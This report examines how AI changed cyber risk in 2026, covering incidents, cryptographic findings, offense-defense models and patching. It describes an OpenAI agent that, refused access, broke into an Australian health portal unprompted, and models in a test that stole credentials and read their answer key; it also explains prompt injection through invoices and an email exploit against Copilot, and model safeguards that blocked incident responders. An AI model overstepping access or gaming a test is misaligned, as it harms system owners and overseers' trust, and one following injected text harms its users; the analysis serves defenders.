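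Some evidence about real systems comes from accidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes an incident at AISI in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, and explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls. These incidents suggest that some real systems are easier to get into than the hardest test networks, but they do not suggest that the models could have stayed unnoticed or done serious damage.

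Hardly any of these tests measure profit. An exception is Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which measures how much simulated money a model can steal from 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Mythos Preview exploited all of them. Real thieves had already robbed every one of these contracts, so the result is weak evidence of how many others are vulnerable. But breaking into a smart contract and taking the money can be a single step, which spares thieves much of the work that slows down other criminals, though they still have to launder the proceeds.

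## When does AI create a new class of cyber risk?

A model that takes over a company's network in 15 hours is doing something skilled people could already do, only more cheaply. Other risks involve targets, causes or patterns of loss that barely existed before AI. The earlier test for these was whether the old defence, properly applied, would still have stopped the attack. That works for break-ins, but it misses harm that nobody intends, and losses that are dangerous mainly because they all come at once. A fuller test has four questions, and a risk is new in kind if the answer to any of them is yes:

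- Do existing defences, properly applied, do little to reduce it?
- Can it cause harm without a human attacker?
- Does it reach a target that did not exist before?
- Does a growing number of attacks make losses strike together that used to strike separately?

The test measures novelty and not size. Every new product is a new target for somebody, and most never cost anyone much.

### When the victim's AI is the target

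The instruction hidden in an invoice that the FBI warned about works because an AI agent's software puts the company's instructions and the invoice's text into one long input. The model bases its next step on all of it, so if the invoice contains a sentence phrased as an order, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

Older software had a similar weakness. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from documents, because they handle both in the same way. Developers train models to ignore orders in documents, and this usually works, but the National Academies point out that generative AI has no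 clear guarantees about its behaviour. An attacker who sends enough documents containing such orders may eventually get a model to obey one.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. The software developer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that an agent can be used to steal data when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the hostile text. An agent that can make payments can do damage just by reading a stranger's text and acting on it.

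Attackers can turn an AI assistant into a way to steal data, but there is little evidence of harm so far. In 2025 the security company Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

Hackers stole far more, $6.34 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance's account of the attack, quoted in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), mentions "compromised internal AI tooling". The main steps below come from that article and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

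| Date | What happened | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer installed a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. | The bait was an installer for an AI coding tool |
| September | A fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. | None |
| 20 October | From the second engineer's computer, the hackers took over the systems of two wallet developers. | The hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools |
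| 29 October | The hackers used stolen credentials to make Binance's wallet-signing service release the money. | None |

Binance worked with other platforms to freeze about $2.85 billion and promised to cover customers' losses, but roughly $3.5 billion remained missing. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats that year, but even a very high success rate did not prevent a loss of this size.

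In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the new thing about the attack was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. The other steps were a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal said none of them needed a model. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but no obvious interest in exaggerating the AI tool's role.

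Segal is probably right about what was new, but that doesn't make the AI tool responsible for a $6.3 billion loss. No public account explains exactly what the tool did. Hostile text may have redirected it, or the hackers may have used it as the engineer would have. They already controlled one computer inside the company, and North Korean groups had carried out similar thefts without any such tool. If they had a 60% chance of succeeding without it and 70% with it (both figures are invented), the tool added $634 million to the expected loss, a tenth of the amount stolen.

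Ordinary precautions could also have prevented the theft. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. If the second engineer had done that, the malware would have had little to steal.

AI agents with access to data or money are therefore a new class of risk, because they are a new kind of target and neither patches nor strong passwords stop them from following text they should ignore. But most of the Binance theft used conventional methods, so we can learn little from it about how much this new risk costs.

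### A break-in that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without being told to. The site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, published overall figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent was refused some information and then found a way in without permission, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

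The direct harm was small. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information, and Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

The Australian government learned of the breach at least 54 days after it happened, when OpenAI emailed a department's generic address on 10 September. Australia's security agencies had not detected it by then. The 54 days are counted from 18 July, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave for the breach. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) places it in June, during a health research task.

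Software has always been able to cause damage without an attacker, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage. But a faulty update doesn't look for another way in when a system refuses it access. The Australian agent did, during what seems to have been ordinary research. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". By contrast, the models that reached real systems during security tests that summer had been given hacking tasks to begin with.

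This is a new kind of cyber risk because there was no human attacker, even though the old defences still work. Marles compared the site's protection to a fence that was not particularly high, and stronger protection might well have kept the agent out.

Estimating the risk needs a different formula, because the usual one starts with the number of attackers, which here is zero:

**expected yearly harm = tasks given to agents × chance that a task leads to a break-in × loss per break-in**

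Suppose people give agents a billion tasks a year and one in ten million leads to a break-in that costs $50,000. There would be 100 break-ins and $5 million in losses. If the rate were one in 100,000, there would be 10,000 break-ins and $500 million in losses. These numbers are invented. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the true rate, so the Australian case can't show which rate is closer.

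The limits on ordinary crime don't apply here either, because an agent doesn't need to make a profit and the threat of prison won't deter it, though it may deter the company that runs it. Australia's inquiry is to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The typical loss is probably lower than in a criminal break-in, since an agent doing research has no use for a ransom. It could still delete or change something important without recognising what it was. The company running the agent can record what it does, restrict its access and switch it off, which gives defenders an advantage they don't have against a criminal's agent.

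### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. In RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use, the key depends on the product of two large prime numbers, which is easy to calculate but can take impractically long to factor. Such systems keep messages secret and also provide digital signatures, which let a computer check, for example, that an update came from the software's maker. If somebody finds a shortcut for solving the underlying problem, everyone who uses that system is exposed, however good their passwords are.

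In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a shortcut for attacking HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack halved HAWK's key strength, and that finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

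Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and a strength of *n* bits means that an attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. Halving the strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack on HAWK recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for codebreakers, in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

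The discovery caused no known harm because nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Testing candidates is meant to find weaknesses before millions of computers depend on them, so the attack probably prevented harm.

The second case involved older technology. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. One gets around older protections on digital signatures and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). American standards ruled out new signatures with keys that short from 2014, and websites now normally use at least 2048 bits, so the weaknesses mainly matter for old equipment and neglected systems.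 Researchers announced them before any known attack, but an attack could have gone unnoticed, since someone who secretly decrypts copied messages need not leave a trace on the victim's computers.

Neither case involved the main cryptography used on today's internet. But in December the American government announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It added that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The new American standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, designed to withstand future quantum computers, do not share these weaknesses.

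Neither the government nor the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have named the systems affected by the companies' nonpublic cryptography research, and it is unclear whether the discoveries break those systems or only weaken them somewhat, according to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Some of the confusion comes from separate papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Those papers did not lead the National Security Agency (NSA) to abandon the standards.

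Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is less reassuring than it would normally be, because outsiders have little to check. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

The companies' actions may be better evidence than their statements. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but have moved that up to the first half of 2027. A presidential order in June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems. The companies would be unlikely to take on so much work early if they thought the weaknesses were trivial, but they would probably move even faster if they expected attacks within weeks.

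Waiting to switch to better cryptography also puts messages sent in the meantime at risk. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. A message sent in 2026 could therefore become readable in 2030, even if its sender had switched by then.

Researchers broke cryptography long before AI could help. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, with about an hour of computing on a single processor core. Losses from a broken system would also be correlated with or without AI. So far, AI has changed the cost and speed of finding weaknesses, so this is a familiar class of risk that may have become much more likely. It would become a new class if AI broke a system in real use by a method that people would not have found in time. The undisclosed weaknesses might be an example, but nobody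 outside a small group can tell.

### One flaw, thousands of victims

Broken cryptography would be an extreme case of correlated loss. Shared software can produce the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will be between $3 million and $20 million in more than 99% of years. If all the companies depend on one program and lose money only when it fails, they will lose nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $1 billion in the other.

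Reality lies between these extremes. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically strays from its average, is

**standard deviation = L × √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))**

where *n* is the number of companies, *p* is each one's chance of a loss, *L* is the size of the loss, and ρ is the correlation between any two companies. With no correlation, the standard deviation is $3.1 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to $10.4 million, and a correlation of 1 raises it to $99.5 million. The expected total is $10 million in every case, so the average alone can't warn an insurer about the bad year.

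So insurers also imagine specific disasters and estimate what they would cost. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published several such scenarios with partners.

| Lloyd's scenario | What happens | Estimated economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Business Blackout* (2015) | Attackers damage generators and black out much of the north-eastern United States | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |
| *Counting the Cost* (2017), cloud failure | Activists sabotage software that cloud companies use to run their customers' servers | $4.6 billion to $53 billion on average, depending on severity |
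| *Counting the Cost* (2017), mass vulnerability | Criminals exploit a flaw in a widely used operating system | $9.7 billion to $28.7 billion on average, depending on severity |
| *Bashe Attack* (2019) | Ransomware spreads by email to about 30 million devices within a day | $85 billion to $193 billion |

These are estimates of what an event would cost if it happened, not of how likely it is. Even the low estimate for the 2019 scenario is more than eight times the White House's figure for NotPetya. All of these estimates predate capable AI agents, so none measures what AI adds.

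Disaster scenarios help separate the chance of a disaster from its size. In the mass vulnerability scenario, a security analyst leaves a bag on a train containing a printed report about a software flaw, and criminals eventually buy the report. An AI model that finds zero-days lets criminals discover such a flaw without the report. Software makers can use the same models to find the flaw first, so the chance of a disaster rises only if the models help attackers more than defenders.

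AI would make less difference to the size of some of these events. The cost of a cloud failure depends mainly on how many customers the cloud company has and how long the failure lasts. Shared software also caused correlated losses well before attackers had capable AI agents. NotPetya spread to its victims by itself. In 2023 the Clop gang stole data through one flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, and the security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 affected organisations.

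Attacks that used to need human work inside each victim's network could grow more in size. Suppose a flaw leaves 10,000 companies exposed for five days. A gang that can attack 20 companies a day will hit 100 of them. If AI agents let it attack 1,000 a day, it will hit 5,000. Without the agents, most of the companies were safe only because the gang ran out of time. Here the added volume creates a new kind of risk, because it turns a few separate losses into one large correlated loss.

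No known attack in 2026 did this on such a scale. The ConnectWise campaign came closest, because it went through a supplier that thousands of organisations shared, but most of the group's targeting failed. Criminals would also struggle to negotiate with 5,000 victims at once, though a state that only wanted to cause disruption would not need to negotiate.

AI products are themselves shared software. If thousands of companies build agents on the same model, a malicious document that fools one agent may fool many of the others. But the model's supplier could also fix the problem for all of them at once.

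AI probably affects the likelihood of the largest disasters more than their maximum size. Modest increases in both can still raise expected harm substantially. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion event doubled from 1% to 2% and the loss grew by half to $15 billion, expected yearly harm would triple from $100 million to $300 million.

### Do established controls still suffice?

The National Academies conclude that AI is "reshaping the structure of cyber operations" as well as speeding them up. They argue in part that attack and defence do not speed up equally, because an attacker can hand scouting and the search for flaws to AI agents and ignore most of the failures, while a defender has to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. They also worry that companies are connecting agents to essential services, where one error or manipulation can pass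 through a series of automated steps before anyone notices.

Several practitioners think established controls can manage most of this. Matt Hartman, a former official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, says companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour (*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson, 2026). Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the recent incidents seriously but rejects the idea that AI that can hack many things would therefore control everything.

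Skeptics' strongest objections concern the most extreme warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet by building a botnet. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei did not explain how the botnet would work, survive or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, added that the most capable models could not copy themselves onto ordinary computers, because they need what are practically supercomputers to run.

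Martin's objection is fair, because nobody can judge how likely the disaster is without knowing how it would happen. Tait's objection is convincing for the largest models copying themselves, but an agent can do damage without leaving its data centre, as the one that got into the Australian portal presumably did. The objection also applies less to smaller models, which are less capable but run on much cheaper machines.

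The two sides disagree less about the more ordinary risks than their language suggests. The practitioners mostly argue that suitable controls exist, while the National Academies doubt that organisations can apply them quickly enough. Binance and the Australian government could have used well-known precautions, but neither did so in time. Replacing weak cryptography is also an established remedy, but it can take years.

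Controls on AI agents also make them somewhat slower and less capable, as Hartman acknowledges. A company that makes an employee check every payment is much safer from a hostile invoice, but it loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

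## Can defenders keep pace with faster attacks?

More attacks don't necessarily cause more harm, because defences can improve too. In the four-factor formula, three times as many attempts leave expected harm unchanged if defenders cut each attempt's chance of success to a third of what it was. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, so the added harm depends on which side benefits more from them.

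### When both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that when attackers and defenders both invest more, for example because both get better tools for finding software flaws, attackers would probably gain at first and defenders later.

In their model, a piece of software has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, at random and independently of each other. A flaw that only the attacker has found is a zero-day, and a flaw that the defender has also found is useless to the attacker. As long as neither side has run out of flaws to find, this gives

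**expected zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N**

Suppose the software has 100 flaws and both sides search equally well.

| Flaws found by each side | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better tools mostly give the attacker more zero-days. Once each side has found more than half the flaws, further progress leaves the attacker with fewer, because the defender has already found so many. But an attacker may need only one zero-day, so defenders could be well past the halfway point and still not feel much safer. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 90, the attacker can still expect nine zero-days, and the defender has to find 99 flaws before the expected number drops below one.

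Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. The conditions also apply to ground invasions, so the table gives them in software terms.

| Condition | Meaning for software | Does it hold with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap exploitation | At modest effort, attackers find flaws that defenders missed | Yes |
| Defensive saturation | With enough effort, defenders find every flaw | Not yet |
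| Local defence superiority | A flaw that defenders have found is useless to attackers | Only once users have installed a fix |
| Aggregative success | One usable flaw is enough for an attack, and without any the attack fails | Partly, because attackers can also steal passwords or trick employees |

Defenders still seem far from saturation, the point at which few flaws are left to find. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* reported that an unreleased model had found critical flaws in browsers and operating systems, which are among the most carefully checked programs. Companies also keep writing new code, and Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them.

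One of their simplifications probably makes the outlook too gloomy. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show helps the defender. Anthropic's work on open-source software provides some evidence of this overlap. The number of flaws its models found that were marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in early November. Some of these may be one model finding the same flaw twice, but others were probably flaws that somebody else had already reported.

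A more serious problem is that the model treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose defenders close only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find. The attacker can then use

**A × (1 − f × D ÷ N)**

flaws. If both sides search equally well, this number starts to fall before they have found everything only if *f* is more than a half. If defenders close a quarter of what they find, better tools help the attacker all the way, and an attacker who finds all 100 flaws can use 75 of them.

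### The patch window

Organisations are fixing a smaller share of the most urgent flaws and taking longer to do so. Verizon found that they fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out flaws that nobody finished fixing, in which case the typical delay is longer.

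A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This used to take skilled people days or weeks. Suppose they needed 21 days after a patch's release to build a working exploit, and AI cuts this to 12 hours (both figures are invented). The table shows the resulting patch window in days of exposure.

| Patch installed after | Days exposed if the exploit takes 21 days | Days exposed if it takes 12 hours |
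|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 13.5 |
| 32 days | 11 | 31.5 |
| 43 days | 22 | 42.5 |
| 180 days | 159 | 179.5 |

Faster attacks nearly double the exposure of an organisation that takes 43 days to patch, but slower patching had already doubled it, from 11 days to 22, before attackers sped up. The change is biggest for an organisation that patches within two weeks, which used to be safe and no longer is. An organisation that takes six months to patch was already exposed for most of that time, so its exposure grows by only 13%.

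In this example, attackers become 42 times as fast, but the typical organisation could get back to 22 days of exposure by patching about twice as fast. Further gains in the attackers' speed would hardly matter because they can save at most another 12 hours, and almost all of the remaining exposure comes from the defenders' own delay. The calculation doesn't cover zero-days, and an exposed organisation won't necessarily be attacked, though cheap AI agents make an attack more likely.

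### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

AI helps defenders most when it finds a flaw before the software is released, because then nobody has to install a patch. It can also search software already in use. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in all of 2025.

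Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, does this on a larger scale. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, when Anthropic expanded it. Outsiders can't check how many of these flaws the partners fixed, because companies often patch their own software without announcing it.

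More is known about open-source software because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities its models have found in it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves an early version of the figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
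| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog is too recent for anyone to have dealt with yet, and some reports are false alarms. About 30,000 more candidate flaws haven't reached maintainers. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and it does not know how many users have installed the 629 patches.

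Critics think these results are poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and links Anthropic to 442 of the 93,450 vulnerabilities published that year. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the 217 came from a status label in Anthropic's ledger, while the count of 629 included every flaw for which a maintainer had released a fix. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it isn't a neutral judge.

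VulnCheck takes the figure of two exploited flaws as a sign that the flaws overall were of little use to attackers, but the figure would also be low if defenders had found dangerous flaws and fixed them in time.

The complaint about overloaded maintainers is stronger. Many open-source projects depend on a few people, often volunteers, who have to read every report. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked, but checked only 17% of the candidates. Of 34 published reports to curl, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still undecided. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%. Since late October, curl has sent low- and medium-severity reports to its public bug list because it gets so many.

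Better reports might help defenders keep pace. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks each flaw before reporting it with proof, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But the search covers only 15 projects, and checking 38,000 candidates that carefully would be hard.

AI can search thousands of programs for flaws at once, and a crash quickly confirms many of those it finds. A fix is harder to test because it has to remove the flaw without breaking anything users rely on, including odd uses the programmer never heard of. In its early work, Anthropic had people write patches by hand, and it has since been trying to automate this. Even when a patch is perfect, every organisation that uses the software has to find out which machines need it, test it alongside other programs and arrange a time to restart systems that people depend on.

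Skipping the tests is risky too, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. Suppose a company tests a patch for ten days to avoid a 1% chance of an outage costing $500,000. Testing saves it $5,000 on average. If each day of delay carries a 0.02% chance of a break-in costing $1 million, the ten-day wait costs $2,000 on average, so testing is worthwhile. If AI triples the daily chance of a break-in, the wait costs $6,000, and the company should install the patch at once and accept the risk of an outage. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how faster attacks can lead to more outages even when every company responds sensibly and no attacker gets in.

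Defenders would gain more from better ways to undo a bad update, and from software that keeps working while it updates, than from wider access to models. Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme in October, but experts quoted in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) still considered fixing flaws the bottleneck.

### The PHP emergency

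In October 2026, defenders had to fix a flaw within days in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because they seemed impossible to exploit (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Earlier in 2026, the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits that let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Calif reported the problem, which became known as PHP2Shell, to the PHP Foundation.

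News of PHP2Shell leaked before the patch was ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies saw the first attempts to exploit it on 17 October, four days before the patch came out. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out the details and break into millions of sites. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the patch.

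Attempted attacks increased sharply after the patch was released on 21 October, but the feared wave of break-ins did not follow. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) counted nine source addresses attacking its decoy servers in the first 48 hours. By 26 October, attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". A few days later, the headline on Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) still described the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports.

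The alarm wasn't foolish, because it is part of the reason so many people patched so quickly. But it is hard to tell how much the patching helped. The exploit may have been difficult to use reliably, or attackers may have quietly got into some servers and not yet done anything noticeable. Defenders can patch quickly again if that is what protected them, but the next leak could go much worse if they were lucky.

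Even an organisation that installed the patch within an hour of its release might still have been exposed for four days. The flaws affected versions of PHP going back more than a decade, and many servers ran old versions. Fixes were available for seven release series, but sites on anything older had to move to a newer version, which can break them. A month later, a related flaw reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*), so defenders had to redo some of the work.

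The case also exposes a weakness in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which the number of flaws is fixed. Leaving the bugs alone was probably reasonable in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit them. Two years later, AI helped turn them into vulnerabilities without anyone changing the code. Other software probably has old bugs that its maintainers consider harmless, and better AI models could make some of those dangerous too.

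### Defenders who could not use the best models

Restricting powerful models can hinder defenders, even though it is meant to give them a head start. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a security test that went wrong. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models stole credentials, reached a production database and read the answer key to the test they were taking. The break-in took hours, and Bloomberg reported that a skilled human would have needed weeks.

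Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring caught the intrusion. To work out what had happened, its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried leading American models, including Claude, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they could run on their own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days.

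The incident became an argument for open-weight models, which defenders can use without an AI company's permission and without sending stolen passwords in the logs outside their own systems. SC Media quoted Hugging Face's advice to have a capable open-weight model vetted and ready before an attack. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and it recovered quickly.

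Attackers benefit from the same freedom, and a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The risk of releasing one also depends on timing. If open-weight models still trail the best ones by 6 to 10 months, as they did in 2025, defenders with early access have roughly that long to fix the flaws the best models can find. In the first seven months of Glasswing, maintainers patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, so the head start could easily run out before most of the flaws are fixed.

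The Hugging Face case doesn't settle the dispute, because the intruders were OpenAI's models, not open-weight ones. An AI company could also have avoided the lockout by approving Hugging Face's security staff in advance. Advance approval would suit large companies with time to apply, but a small firm usually learns it needs access on the day of the attack. It also wouldn't help a company that doesn't want to send its stolen passwords to anyone else. So defenders have a good case for keeping some open-weight models available. The case for releasing every new model as soon as it is ready is much weaker, because most defenders need a capable model more than the newest one.

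### Temporary advantage or lasting one?

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports a similar warning from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others, who published an open letter on 27 August 2026 calling on governments and companies to act. The phrase "We have a limited window" made the headlines, including that of *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* (Welch, 2026).

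These two warnings concern different periods. The companies' window is the time left to strengthen defences before attackers have the best tools, while the National Academies' near term is the period in which attackers are ahead. The second could follow the first, and the more flaws defenders fix during the window, the less attackers can do afterwards. Several of the signatories sell the AI that they want defenders to use, but that doesn't make their warning wrong. It would be easier to judge if they had given a date.

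Some organisations may never reach the stage at which defenders gain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that this stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies investing in defence. If attackers get better tools and a company does nothing, the company is worse off, however good the available defences are. Many schools, hospitals and small firms have no security staff to run an AI model or act on what it finds.

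Optimists can point to Firefox, where an AI model took two weeks to find flaws that might otherwise have taken months to find. War on the Rocks published a plain-language version of the long-run argument that defenders will eventually find every flaw. That remains possible for a single well-funded program, but software as a whole is not close to that point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether investment in defensive AI will help more than it hurts, since tools that detect flaws can also help attackers.

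*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, because "balance" can refer to the amount of damage, the difficulty of attacking or the incentive to attack, and the sensible goal is to help defenders in any case. That is good advice for choosing policies, but anyone estimating future losses still needs an answer, which may differ from one defender to another. The maker of a browser that updates itself can get a fix to most users within days, so it has a good chance of gaining an advantage over attackers. A hospital with a scanner that runs ten-year-old software may never receive a fix, so attackers could keep their advantage until the hospital replaces the machine.

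## How do security practitioners estimate likelihood and loss?

The hospital with the ten-year-old scanner has to decide whether a new one is worth the money, which depends on how likely an attack is and how much an attack would cost. Security staff make the same kind of judgment about every server and supplier, and many of them record it as a colour rating.

### Colours and single numbers

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Staff put each danger in a box, and the box's colour, from green to red, determines how urgently they deal with it. The method is popular because it takes minutes and needs no data, but it can rank dangers in the wrong order. As an invented example, suppose a company calls a yearly chance of 1% to 10% "unlikely", a chance of 10% to 50% "possible", and a loss of $1 million to $10 million "major".

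| | Chance per year | Loss | Box | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware in the factory | 9% | $9 million | Unlikely, major | $810,000 |
| Theft of customer records | 11% | $1.1 million | Possible, major | $121,000 |

The matrix gives the theft a more urgent colour than the ransomware, although the expected loss from the ransomware is nearly seven times as large. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in 2008 that a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more common dangers cause smaller losses, which is roughly true of cyberattacks.

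Matrices are even worse at showing uplift. If AI raised the chance of the theft from 11% to 45%, the expected loss would quadruple, but the theft would stay in the same box. Raising the chance of the ransomware attack from 9% to 11% would move it to a different box, even though the expected loss would grow by only about a fifth.

An older alternative, which American government guidance recommended in 1979, uses money instead of colours:

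**annualised loss expectancy = incidents per year × loss per incident**

A company that expects 0.08 incidents a year (one every twelve and a half years) at $1 million each has an annualised loss expectancy of $80,000. A backup system that would halve the loss from each incident saves $40,000 a year on average, so it isn't worth $60,000 a year. But the incident rate and the cost per incident are both guesses, and their product doesn't show how uncertain they are.

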